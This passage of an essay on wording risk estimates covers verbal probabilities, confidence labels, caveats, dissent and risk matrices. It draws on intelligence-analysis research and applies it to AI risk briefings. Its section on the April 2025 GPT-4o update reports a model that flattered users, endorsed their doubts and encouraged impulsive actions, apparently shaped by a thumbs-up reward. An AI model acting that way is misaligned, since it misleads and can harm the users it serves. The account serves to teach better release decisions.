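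Readers who know the list may also apply it where the writer did not. Anthropic calls severe undetected misalignment "very unlikely". A congressional aide who handles intelligence reports could take that to mean a 5–20% chance, which may be far higher than the company meant. Anthropic also uses the phrase "somewhat likely" about its safeguards, and that phrase is not on the list.

### The "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

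In early 1961 President Kennedy asked the military to evaluate a CIA plan to land a force of Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the chiefs had agreed among themselves that the chance was about 30%. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the chiefs' report, said they had expected others to read "a fair chance" as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. The invasion failed, and Gray came to believe that the vague wording had made the mistake possible.

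Much of this account comes from a book published in 1979, long after everyone knew the outcome. The "favorable assessment" of the chance of initial military success that the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave just before the phrase could also have misled Kennedy. They warned that ultimate success would need a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, and that their information about the exiles' fighting ability was second- and third-hand. The State Department's official summary of the records, *Summary of Print Volume X*, describes the "fair chance" as conditional on significant local support within the first two days.

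Kennedy therefore had to work out the overall odds himself from a good chance of a successful landing and an unknown chance of an uprising. Given a combined figure of 30%, he might still have gone ahead with the invasion, but he could hardly have thought the odds were favourable, and he could have asked why they were so low.

### How readers interpret the official terms

A fixed list helps only if readers know what the terms mean. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, compared four ways of presenting them. Their 924 participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. One group saw only the words. A second could click on a link to the official table, a third could see the term's numerical range by hovering over it, and a fourth saw the range in brackets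 beside the term. Participants then gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report writers had in mind.

The researchers measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two would overlap by 10 percentage points out of a combined span of 19, a score of 53%. The average score was 32% with words alone and 66% with numbers in brackets. The link and the mouse-over produced no substantial gain. In an earlier experiment with the terms used in UN climate reports, participants opened a linked table only about one time in eight.

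Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this measure penalised people for being precise. A participant who took "likely" to mean 60–75% would score only 60%, although that range lies within the official 55–80%. They rescored the answers by the share of each participant's range that fell inside the official one. Brackets still scored highest, at 82%, compared with 60% for both the link and the mouse-over and 51% for words alone. On both measures, the results support putting the number in the sentence rather than in a glossary elsewhere in the document. The participants were members of the public, more than half of them in Australia, so regular readers of intelligence reports might do better.

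"Unlikely" caused the most trouble, with an average overlap of 56% even on the more generous measure. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) asked people what percentage best captured the word, and the average answer was 48%. Individual answers varied widely, and some people may have had no number in mind. Even so, an analyst who writes "unlikely" cannot assume readers will take it to mean well below 50%.

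### How numbers affect decisions

Critics worry that numerical estimates create an illusion of rigour, which could encourage leaders to take risks on weak evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this and related concerns on 407 national security professionals at two US military colleges and 3,017 people online.

In the first experiment, participants considered military decisions. One scenario described three American aid workers held hostage by ISIS. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound, and that special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive if they were there. Others read 65% and 80% instead. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the raid and for waiting for more information.

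Numbers made online participants more cautious, lowering their support for action by 0.45 points across all the scenarios. Among the 199 officials who read only the hostage scenario, numbers lowered support for action from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the other 208 officials, who read several scenarios, support for action fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. These results are good reason to doubt that numbers make readers reckless, but only mixed evidence that they make officials more careful.

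Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser did not establish why numbers had this effect. One possible reason is that readers can multiply them. Multiplying 65% by 80% gives 52%, so the raid had only about an even chance of saving the hostages, although "likely" and "very likely" sound encouraging together.

Extra caution is not always an improvement, since delay can also lead to deaths. In a briefing for a lab leader, numbers might reduce support for whatever the briefing proposes, whether that is releasing a model or halting one. Nobody appears to have tested this.

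Words can also convey advice that the writer did not intend. Collins and Mandel asked participants to imagine a financial adviser's forecast for a share. In the first experiment, with 258 participants, the adviser said the share was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. "Unlikely" draws attention to the rise not happening, which suggests that the client should not buy. "A 20% chance" draws attention to the rise, so the advice is less clear. In the second experiment, with 601 participants, those who heard "unlikely" rated the implied recommendation as clearer than the probability, while those who heard a number rated the probability as clearer.

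When the share rose despite a low forecast, advisers who had given a number kept more credibility than those who had said "unlikely", but when it did not rise, those who had said "unlikely" had more credibility. For high-probability forecasts, it made no difference whether advisers used a number or a word. Analysts therefore should not expect numbers always to protect their reputations, although earlier experiments had seemed to suggest that they would.

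Collins and Mandel recommend stating forecasts in numbers and giving advice separately, with reasons. In an AI risk analysis, "A serious incident is unlikely" can sound like approval to release the model. Readers are much less likely to make that mistake with "We estimate a 2% chance of a serious incident, and we recommend a delay because the loss would be so large."

### Overconfident estimates

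Numbers have a disadvantage for the people who produce estimates. In a second experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked participants 35 questions about world affairs, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven verbal terms. The researchers scored the answers with the Brier score, a standard measure of error:

**Brier score = average of (p − o)²**

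Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Officials who used numbers had scores 14% worse than those who used words, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Their estimates averaged 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used words. Much of the difference came from the weakest performers, and there was no reliable gap among the better half of participants. The size of the gap also depends on how researchers convert words into numbers for scoring. Two other conversion methods reduced it to 6% and 8% among officials.

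A much larger study found serious overconfidence whether people expressed likelihood in words or numbers. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. The officials took the survey as part of their courses at four institutions in North America and Europe. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and judged the chance that each was true. Most statements concerned current facts, and some were forecasts.

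Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Those who used words did no better in this respect, since 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. All 19 groups of students were overconfident, and their overconfidence was at least as bad for forecasts as for facts.

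The officials knew something about the subject, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But their overconfidence cancelled this out. Someone who answers 90% to a set of statements of which 57% are true gets a Brier score of about 0.35, while an answer of 57% would score about 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50% every time. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

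A randomly chosen group of officials first spent about two minutes reading about the mistakes of earlier participants. The text charted those participants' overconfidence and explained that almost all of them would have scored better with less extreme answers. This group averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who had not read it, and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. The gain is worthwhile for two minutes' reading, but the group still did worse on average than if they had answered 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so the study cannot show how long the benefit lasts.

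The survey measured quick individual judgments, and officials would presumably take more care over a real decision. But readers also make quick judgments when they adjust an analyst's figure by intuition. A legislator may treat "2%" as zero because nothing has gone wrong yet, or as 20% after a week of alarming news. In both cases, the legislator replaces the analyst's estimate with the kind of unaided judgment that performed so badly in the survey.

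Analysts can be overconfident too, and Friedman advises readers to correct other people's estimates as well as their own. If a claim seems likely, they should treat the chance as closer to 60% than 90%, and if it seems unlikely, as closer to 40% than 10%. That may be sensible for claims like those in the survey, but would be a serious mistake for rare events. A reader who moved a 2% risk towards 40% would buy every precaution in the invented example, including the one that wastes money.

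Finished analyses don't always err in the same direction either. Friedman cites an evaluation which found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident, so moving them towards 50% would have made them worse. By contrast, 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates were overconfident at first and improved over time.

Readers who distrust a figure would do better to ask how similar estimates by the same analysts have turned out, and what evidence would change this one. They can also change their decision threshold, because how much a loss matters is for them to judge. An executive who wants to be especially careful can act on any risk of 1% or more without pretending that a 2% risk is 10%.

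### The case for words

The most common argument for stating likelihood in words rather than numbers is that numbers suggest more precision than the evidence can support. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council, which produces National Intelligence Estimates, explained that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, the author of a leading intelligence textbook, asks how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, apart from conveying greater conviction.

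Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lost when rounded to the middle of a verbal category. They used 888,328 forecasts of world events by 1,832 volunteers in a forecasting tournament. For forecasters as a whole, rounding to Directive 203's seven terms increased the average error by 0.7%. Rounding to three levels, such as "low", "medium" and "high", increased it by 12%, and rounding to two increased it by 31%. The increases were larger for the best 2% of forecasters, at 6%, 236% and 562%, partly because their errors were small to begin with.

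The extra detail in numerical forecasts was therefore real information, though for most forecasters Directive 203's list preserved nearly all of it. The case for numbers is strongest when the analyst is very good or the alternative is a coarse label. The tournament provides little evidence about long-term catastrophic risk, because volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. The Brier score is also barely affected by errors about rare events. If the true chance is 0.1%, an analyst who says 1% overstates the expected loss tenfold but adds only about 0.00008 to the expected score, while one who says 60% when the truth is 50% adds 0.01.

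Words are also easier than numbers for many people. Some analysts find it unnatural to put a number on a judgment, and some readers have trouble with percentages. In their research review *Words or numbers?*, Dhami and Mandel (2021) accept both points but argue that training and practice can reduce these problems, whereas words are inherently ambiguous. Kent's opponents similarly argued that many readers want only the general idea and will miss even a well-drawn distinction. That is a good reason to put a familiar word beside the number, but not to leave the number out.

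The hardest case is a risk that nobody knows how to quantify. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote of some future events, "We simply do not know", and some AI risks may be like that. Calling such a risk "unlikely" or "low" still implies a probability, but one that is harder to check than a number. If the analyst has no basis for an estimate, it is more honest to say so, as Kent intended with "possible". The analyst can still describe how the harm could happen and give the reader's decision threshold. If there is some basis for an estimate, even a range as wide as 0.1% to 10% is more informative than "low".

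### Frequencies, ranges and framing

Writers can also express a probability as a frequency. "A 2% chance in a year" becomes "Of 1,000 developers like this one, about 20 would have a serious incident in a year." Some readers find this easier to picture, and it requires the writer to say which group and period the figure covers. Writers should compare risks using the same denominator, because "20 in 1,000" and "5 in 1,000" are easier to compare than "1 in 50" and "1 in 200".

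Frequencies can also mislead when the event has seldom or never happened. Describing a risk as 20 incidents per 1,000 frontier developers can suggest that someone counted actual incidents, when there are not 1,000 such developers. That wording suits an estimate from accident records, but an estimate from expert judgment needs a label, such as "In our judgment, the chance is about 2%, or 1 in 50."

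A range can define a term, as in "almost no chance (1–5%)", or show how uncertain the analyst is, as in the invented example "2%, with a range of 0.2% to 10%". The range in the invented example is too wide for any single term in Directive 203, since it starts below the bottom of the list and ends in "very unlikely". The writer should give the best estimate along with the range, or readers may use the midpoint instead, which here is 5.1%. The writer should also say how likely the true figure is to fall inside the range, because a range meant to capture it 50% of the time is much narrower than one meant to capture it 95% of the time.

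A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same facts lead people to different judgments. Friedman found one in officials' estimates. For example, some officials estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such a pair of questions should add up to 100%, but across 280 pairs they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. People who commission AI risk estimates should therefore ask some analysts how likely the safeguards are to fail and others how likely they are to hold. If estimates of rare events have even a small part of this bias, the bias could be larger than the risk itself.

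Writers face a similar choice between "a 2% chance of harm" and "a 98% chance of no harm". Both are accurate, but they make the same change look larger or smaller. If a safeguard halves the risk, a writer can say that it cuts the chance of harm from 2% to 1%, which sounds impressive, or that it raises the chance of no harm from 98% to 99%, which sounds trivial. A writer who wants a release approved has a reason to state the chance of no harm, and one who wants a delay has a reason to state the chance of harm.

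Kent told readers that "unlikely" meant odds of about three to one against an event, or a one-in-four chance of it happening. An AI risk analysis can also give both figures in one sentence: "We estimate a 2% chance of a serious incident this year and a 98% chance of none." The chance of harm should come first, because readers compare it with their decision threshold. Friedman's experiment concerned people who make estimates, so it does not show how much giving 2% rather than 98% would sway a reader.

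### Wording for the three readers

The participants in these experiments were mostly military officers, civilian officials and members of the public. None of the experiments studied lab leaders, company boards or elected legislators as a separate group. Most of the probabilities participants read were between 20% and 80%, far above many estimates of severe AI risk. The results still support some ways of stating likelihood more than others.

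There is a strong case for giving a lab leader a number, as in "We estimate a 2% chance of a serious incident in the next year, with a range of 0.2% to 10%, and the delay is worthwhile if the chance is above 1.25%." The bigger danger may be that the staff who produce the figure are overconfident. Doing a short calibration exercise first would take very little effort, though nobody has shown that it works for estimates of rare AI failures.

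An executive needs to be able to tell a forecast from advice. The closest evidence that people confuse the two comes from Collins and Mandel's experiments with imaginary investments, in which participants took "unlikely" as a recommendation. They were members of the public with no money at stake, and a board that debates a paper may react differently. A board paper could say, "The chance is about 2% a year, well below the 5.6% at which this safeguard would pay for itself," and then give the recommendation separately.

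For legislators, the number should be in the same sentence as the word, because an aide may copy the sentence without the glossary. The number should also cover the whole group that the law would affect. If each of ten developers has a 2% chance of a serious incident this year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 18%. A legislator who sees only the 2% could badly underestimate the problem. The experiments with officials are probably a fair guide to how legislative staff would read such a sentence. They do not show whether an aide who rewrites the briefing would keep the number, or whether seeing it would make a legislator who faces voters more cautious.

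## Keeping confidence, caveats and dissent

An aide may keep the probability in an estimate but cut the words that convey confidence, which is how good the evidence for the estimate is and how far new information could move it. Two estimates can have the same probability but very different levels of confidence.

Suppose an executive receives two estimates of the rate of serious failure, both 10% (the figures are invented). The first comes from an insurer's records of 1,000 projects that used an older kind of software, 100 of which had a serious failure. The second comes from engineers' trials of a new AI agent on ten projects, one of which had a serious failure. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 12% for the insurer's records, but from less than 1% to about 45% for the trials.

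Suppose ten more projects of each kind finish, with three failures in each group. The estimate rises from 10% to 10.2% for the older software and to 20% for the agent. An executive who takes a precaution only if the risk is at least 15% would initially decline it in both cases. Ten more trials could reverse that decision for the agent, but ten more records could not reverse it for the older software even if every project failed. If trials are cheap, the executive should order some before deciding, but an executive told only "10%" would not know that more trials could change the decision.

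### What confidence consists of

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" covers three things analysts should report separately: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information could change the judgment.

Evidence is reliable to the extent that the estimate depends on facts about the case rather than the analyst's starting assumptions. A doctor can tell a patient that a rare disease is very unlikely because hardly anyone has it, or because many tests found no sign of it. The probability may be the same, but the second estimate is more reliable because it depends on tests of this patient.

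In 2007 US analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but they could find none of the programme's other parts. Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, recalls telling President Bush that he could therefore offer the judgment only "with low confidence". Bush decided not to bomb the reactor, because his policy on pre-emptive attacks required an imminent threat.

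The range of reasonable opinion is how far well-informed people could differ. When President Obama asked how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team answered 95% and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, answered 60%. When Obama asked why, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after recent successes, while his own experience with Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Averaging the two estimates to about 78% would have hidden both the disagreement and the reason for it.

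Responsiveness is how much the estimate could move if analysts had more time and resources. In autumn 2010 Obama told officials to look for better evidence about the compound. By the following spring they had run out of practical ways to get it, and every delay gave the occupants more time to leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that responsiveness was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed, and that it determined the timing of the raid. The Syrian reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material, so Bush had time to wait for more information.

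In standard decision theory, someone who must choose today should treat a well-supported 10% probability and a speculative one alike. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this but add that decision-makers must also justify the harm they do to others. Courts do not convict on even a strong hunch, and a legislator who restricts a company's product may likewise need evidence that would withstand public scrutiny, even if the expected benefits already exceed the costs.

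Friedman and Zeckhauser tested these ideas on 223 military officers and civilian officials at the US National War College. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the rescue scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a particular compound at 60% or 75%. The researchers also randomly varied whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their assessment.

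The probability, disagreement among the analysts and the prospect of new information each had a statistically significant effect on support for acting. The effect of reliable evidence narrowly missed significance. Officials were most willing to wait when further investigation could change the assessment, rating waiting at 5.32 on a seven-point scale if the analysts disagreed and 5.19 if they did not. When further investigation was unlikely to help, disagreement raised the rating from 4.31 to 5.01.

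Some officials therefore wanted to wait for information that would probably never come. A writer who reports a disagreement should also say whether more work could settle it. The experiment shows that officials notice these distinctions, but because the scenarios were short and hypothetical, it doesn't show how much weight officials would give them in a real crisis.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated the three parts of their confidence on five-point scales. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. For a quarter of the forecasts, the ratings differed by at least three points. A single label such as "moderate confidence" would not have shown those differences.

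### How readers interpret confidence labels

Intelligence agencies nevertheless use a single confidence label of "high", "moderate" or "low". A 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University describes years of confusion over what the label means. In 2007, Directive 203 first required agencies to state their confidence but did not define the term, so agencies chose their own criteria. All emphasised the quality of their sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the possibility of deception. Analysts appear to choose "moderate" by default.

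The paper's example of a nonsensical statement is that one country "almost certainly will invade" another tomorrow, but that the analysts have low confidence in this judgment. Hayden told Bush something very similar about Syria, and it helped Bush decide. The combination makes sense if the near-certainty comes from background knowledge and the low confidence reflects a lack of direct evidence, but it sounds absurd if "confidence" just means probability.

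Many people confuse confidence with probability. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts. A confidence term should change the width of the range a reader has in mind without moving its midpoint. But among both analysts and lay participants, the terms moved the estimate more than they changed the width. A reader of "10%, low confidence" may therefore come away with a different number instead of a wider range.

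A glossary is not enough to help readers interpret confidence levels. In two experiments, with 275 and 796 participants, Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, presented descriptions of military operations abroad. Numerical ranges helped participants interpret the probability terms but not the confidence levels, even when the ranges varied with the level of confidence. In a further experiment with 510 people, participants' approval of the operation corresponded better to the stated confidence when Duke also told them where the analyst's uncertainty came from.

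Writers should therefore replace the confidence label with the reason for it, or at least put the reason beside it. For the AI agent, they could write, "We estimate a 10% chance of a serious failure, but we ran only ten trials, and ten more could halve or double the estimate."

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies issued two versions of their assessment of Iraq's weapons. One was a classified National Intelligence Estimate, which members of Congress could read, and the other was a 28-page white paper for the public. The Senate Intelligence Committee later compared them.

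Work on the white paper began in May 2002, after National Security Council officials asked for a public document, according to *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004). Senators did not request the classified estimate until September, with a vote on war due the following month, and the agencies completed it within weeks. Officials at the National Intelligence Council then adapted its key judgments, the list of conclusions at the front, for the white paper, which came out on 4 October. The Los Angeles Times later printed several passages from the two versions side by side in *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

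| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" of agents, "probably including" the same four |
| Chemical stocks | "Although we have little specific information", Iraq probably had at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500 | Iraq probably had "a few hundred metric tons" |
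| Biological weapons | Iraq could deliver them by bomb, missile, sprayer or covert operative | The same, "including potentially against the U.S. homeland" |
| Drones | Probably for delivering biological agents, but the Air Force's intelligence director disagreed | Probably for delivering biological agents, according to most analysts |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies linked them to a nuclear programme, but the Energy Department thought they were probably not part of it | Most specialists linked them to a nuclear programme, but "some" thought they were probably for conventional weapons |

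Without "we judge" and "we assess", the conclusions read as facts. The line on chemical stocks kept the word "probably", so readers still had a rough probability, but they no longer knew how little evidence supported it. The missing dissents mattered because the dissenters included the Air Force, which had the main responsibility for technical analysis of drones, and the Energy Department, which had the government's best nuclear experts. Readers who saw only "most analysts" could tell that the dissenters were a minority, but not that they had this expertise.

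The phrase about the homeland probably changed the meaning most. Elsewhere in the classified estimate, analysts wrote that Iraq would attempt such attacks if its leaders feared an imminent or unavoidable assault on the regime, or possibly for revenge. The white paper mentioned the possible attack but not that condition. Its readers might therefore think an invasion would prevent an attack on the United States, while anyone with the full estimate could conclude that an invasion might provoke one.

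The intelligence officer in charge of the white paper told the committee that removing "we" was purely stylistic. He had not known whether the intelligence agencies or the whole government would publish the document, and "we" would have made no sense if the whole government did. The committee replied that a 1998 white paper on Iraq had conveyed doubt without "we", in phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". "US intelligence agencies judge" would have worked too.

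Officials had a separate reason for not naming the agencies that disagreed. They worried that Iraq might learn which innocent explanations sounded believable. The concern was reasonable, but they could still have written that some of the government's leading specialists disagreed. Nobody explained the homeland phrase, and a committee aide told the Los Angeles Times that George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, and Stuart Cohen, who had overseen the estimate, did not know who had inserted it.

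Even if every edit had an innocent motive, together the edits slanted the white paper. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice-chairman, said the changes "broke all in one direction, toward a more dangerous scenario". That is very nearly true, although the paper gained a "probably" before the list of chemical agents. An editor who checks each change alone can miss a pattern like this, so someone should also read all the changes together and check which way they push the reader.

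The public could not make that check. Democratic senators who had the classified estimate protested, and Tenet soon released more of it, including the judgment that Iraq was unlikely to attack the United States unless US military action provoked it. But according to the National Security Archive (2004), a group that obtains and publishes government documents, the White House did not release the estimate's main findings until July 2003, after the invasion.

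The assessment would still have been wrong with every caveat restored. A presidential commission concluded in *Case Study*, its chapter on Iraq, that the classified estimate was itself wrong about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Nearly all the information on mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. The aluminium tubes had the same dimensions and material as tubes for rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The commission faulted the analysts for not telling policymakers how thin their evidence was.

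The classified estimate also expressed "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, but did not define the term. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant a 90% chance, or a 60% chance on which most analysts agreed. A faithful summary will repeat any overconfidence in the original analysis.

The editing is also unlikely to have caused the war. Prados notes in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a draft of the white paper existed in July 2002, two months before senators asked for the estimate. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, so the push for war seems to have come from outside the agencies. Senator Pat Roberts, the committee's chairman, said in 2004 that he doubted Congress would have voted for war had it known what the committee later discovered. He was referring to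 the weakness of the intelligence rather than the editing, and members of Congress already had access to the classified version. Nobody has measured how much the white paper's wording changed public support or anyone's vote.

### The GPT-4o release

Readers of the white paper never learned who had dissented, but OpenAI knew in April 2025 that some of its expert testers had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and released it anyway. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

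OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the decision. Before a release, staff ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests mostly for harm by malicious users, and an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Experienced staff also held long conversations with the model, which the company called "vibe checks". The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

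Because OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, it had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague objection, and it relied on the numbers. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

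The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped cause the sycophancy. The company's A/B tests used the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people could be expected to do well on them. The expert testers were the more independent check, and a summary for the person approving the release should have made that clear.

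Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and publish known limitations with each update.

This is the company's own account, published a week after the release, when everyone knew that the testers had been right. OpenAI did not disclose how many testers had doubts, or how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If testers object to most releases, blocking a release whenever they object would be unworkable. A more specific objection would have been easier to act on, such as (with invented numbers) "Three of our eight testers found that the model agreed with obviously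 bad plans. We have no test for this, but could build one in a week." Analysts who summarise dissent should ask the dissenters for that level of detail.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Many experts leave out caveats because they fear looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 BBC News website readers.

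In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The small drop for the range could easily have been chance. Trust in the report's writers was about the same with the range (4.58) as with the estimate alone (4.55), but fell to 4.19 with the vague sentence.

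A second experiment confirmed that vague wording lowered trust in the number, but found no effect on trust in the writers. Halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers may therefore accept a range without understanding what its width means for them. A writer can help by stating the consequence, for example "The delay is worthwhile at the top of this range but not at the bottom."

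Later research largely agrees. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues ran an international experiment with 10,519 people during the COVID-19 pandemic for *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (2021). A later version of the paper reports that an unquantified statement of uncertainty consistently lowered trust in the information, and lowered it more than a range did. It lowered trust in the source in only one of two studies. The paper advises against replacing a quantified uncertainty with a general remark that there is "some uncertainty".

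The effect of admitting uncertainty on an expert's reputation may depend on whether people are judging honesty or competence. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites evidence that such admissions can make a source seem more honest but, to some people, less competent. It also notes that many studies have found no effect on trust.

These results should reassure analysts, but they come mostly from members of the public reading about official statistics and similar facts. The unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, whereas the top of a range for AI risk can be fifty times the bottom. Executives might trust an analyst less after seeing a range that wide, but none of these experiments tested that. If the evidence is that poor, they should trust the number somewhat less.

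### Caveats that must survive shortening

Vague caveats such as "there is some uncertainty" are worth cutting because they give readers nothing to act on and may lower their trust. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that one of its models could not replace rare weapons experts. A summary of that judgment would be more useful if it gave the reason for the doubt instead of those words.

Even the shortest version should identify the weakest evidence its conclusion depends on, in the same sentence as the conclusion. For Iraq's chemical stocks, the weakness was that the agencies had little specific information, as they admitted. For the AI agent, it is the number of trials.

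A dissent should also stay if it comes from the people who know most about the point in dispute. Expertise matters more than numbers, so the Air Force's lone objection on drones deserved a place, while an objection from a larger group of non-specialists might not have. Whoever commissions an analysis should decide which experts matter for each question before the results are in, as with the other items in the fixed core, and include those experts' dissent in that core. If security requires anonymity, the writer can describe the dissenters' expertise without naming them.

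Readers also need to know what evidence would change the conclusion and how soon they could get it. Without this, a lab leader may release a model a week before a decisive test, or wait months for evidence that will never arrive.

A briefing can state its confidence, caveats and dissent in a few sentences. One on the AI agent could read: "We estimate a 10% chance of a serious failure per project, based on only ten trials. Our head of security puts it at 25%, because no trial involved a hostile user. Ten more trials, with hostile users, would take two weeks and could reverse our advice."

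## Ratings, colour charts and legal thresholds

Even a briefing of a few sentences is too long for a company register of 200 risks, or for a law that developers must apply to themselves before training. Organisations therefore often replace a risk's probability and severity with a single rating, such as "low", "high" or "critical". Ratings let managers sort a long list quickly and agree beforehand what each category requires, for example that every "high" risk goes to the board.

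But someone who sees only "medium" cannot work out the probability or the size of the loss, and so cannot compare the risk with a decision threshold. The rating also hides how close the risk is to the next category and how good the evidence is. Ratings can't be added together either. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes a warning from the international standard on risk assessment that no particular number of low risks equals a medium one. The ten developers in the earlier example, with a 2% risk each, could all be rated "low", which would hide the 18% chance of at least one incident among them.

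### The risk matrix

Many ratings in company reports come from a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each risk takes the colour of the square it falls in, usually green, yellow or red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

In an invented example, a chart scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each axis at 0.5. Risks below both cuts are "low", risks above both are "high", and the rest are "medium". A risk with a likelihood of 0.51 and a severity of 0.02 is therefore "medium", while one with a likelihood of 0.49 and a severity of 0.49 is "low". Multiplying likelihood by severity gives expected losses of 0.0102 and 0.2401, so the "low" risk has about 24 times the expected loss of the "medium" one. A manager who relied on these ratings and had money for only one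 precaution would spend it on the smaller risk.

Both risks in this example lie close to a cut, but matrices can also misrank risks that don't. Cox found that they can do worse than a coin toss when the more severe events are also the less likely ones. Vatanpour and colleagues give Cox's formula for this pattern as likelihood = z − severity. If z is 0.75, every "low" risk in the grid above has an expected loss between 0.125 and 0.141, and every "medium" risk has one below 0.125, so the matrix gets every comparison between the two categories wrong. AI risks may well follow a similar pattern, since chatbots make small mistakes every day, while catastrophic failures are rare or have never happened.

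Cox also set out three conditions for a sensible matrix, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains:

- Every red risk must be larger than every green one.
- A risk that grows steadily in likelihood and severity must not jump from green to red without passing through yellow.
- Squares that contain risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least where the colour is red or green.

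Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets all three conditions. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right corner is red, and everything else is yellow.

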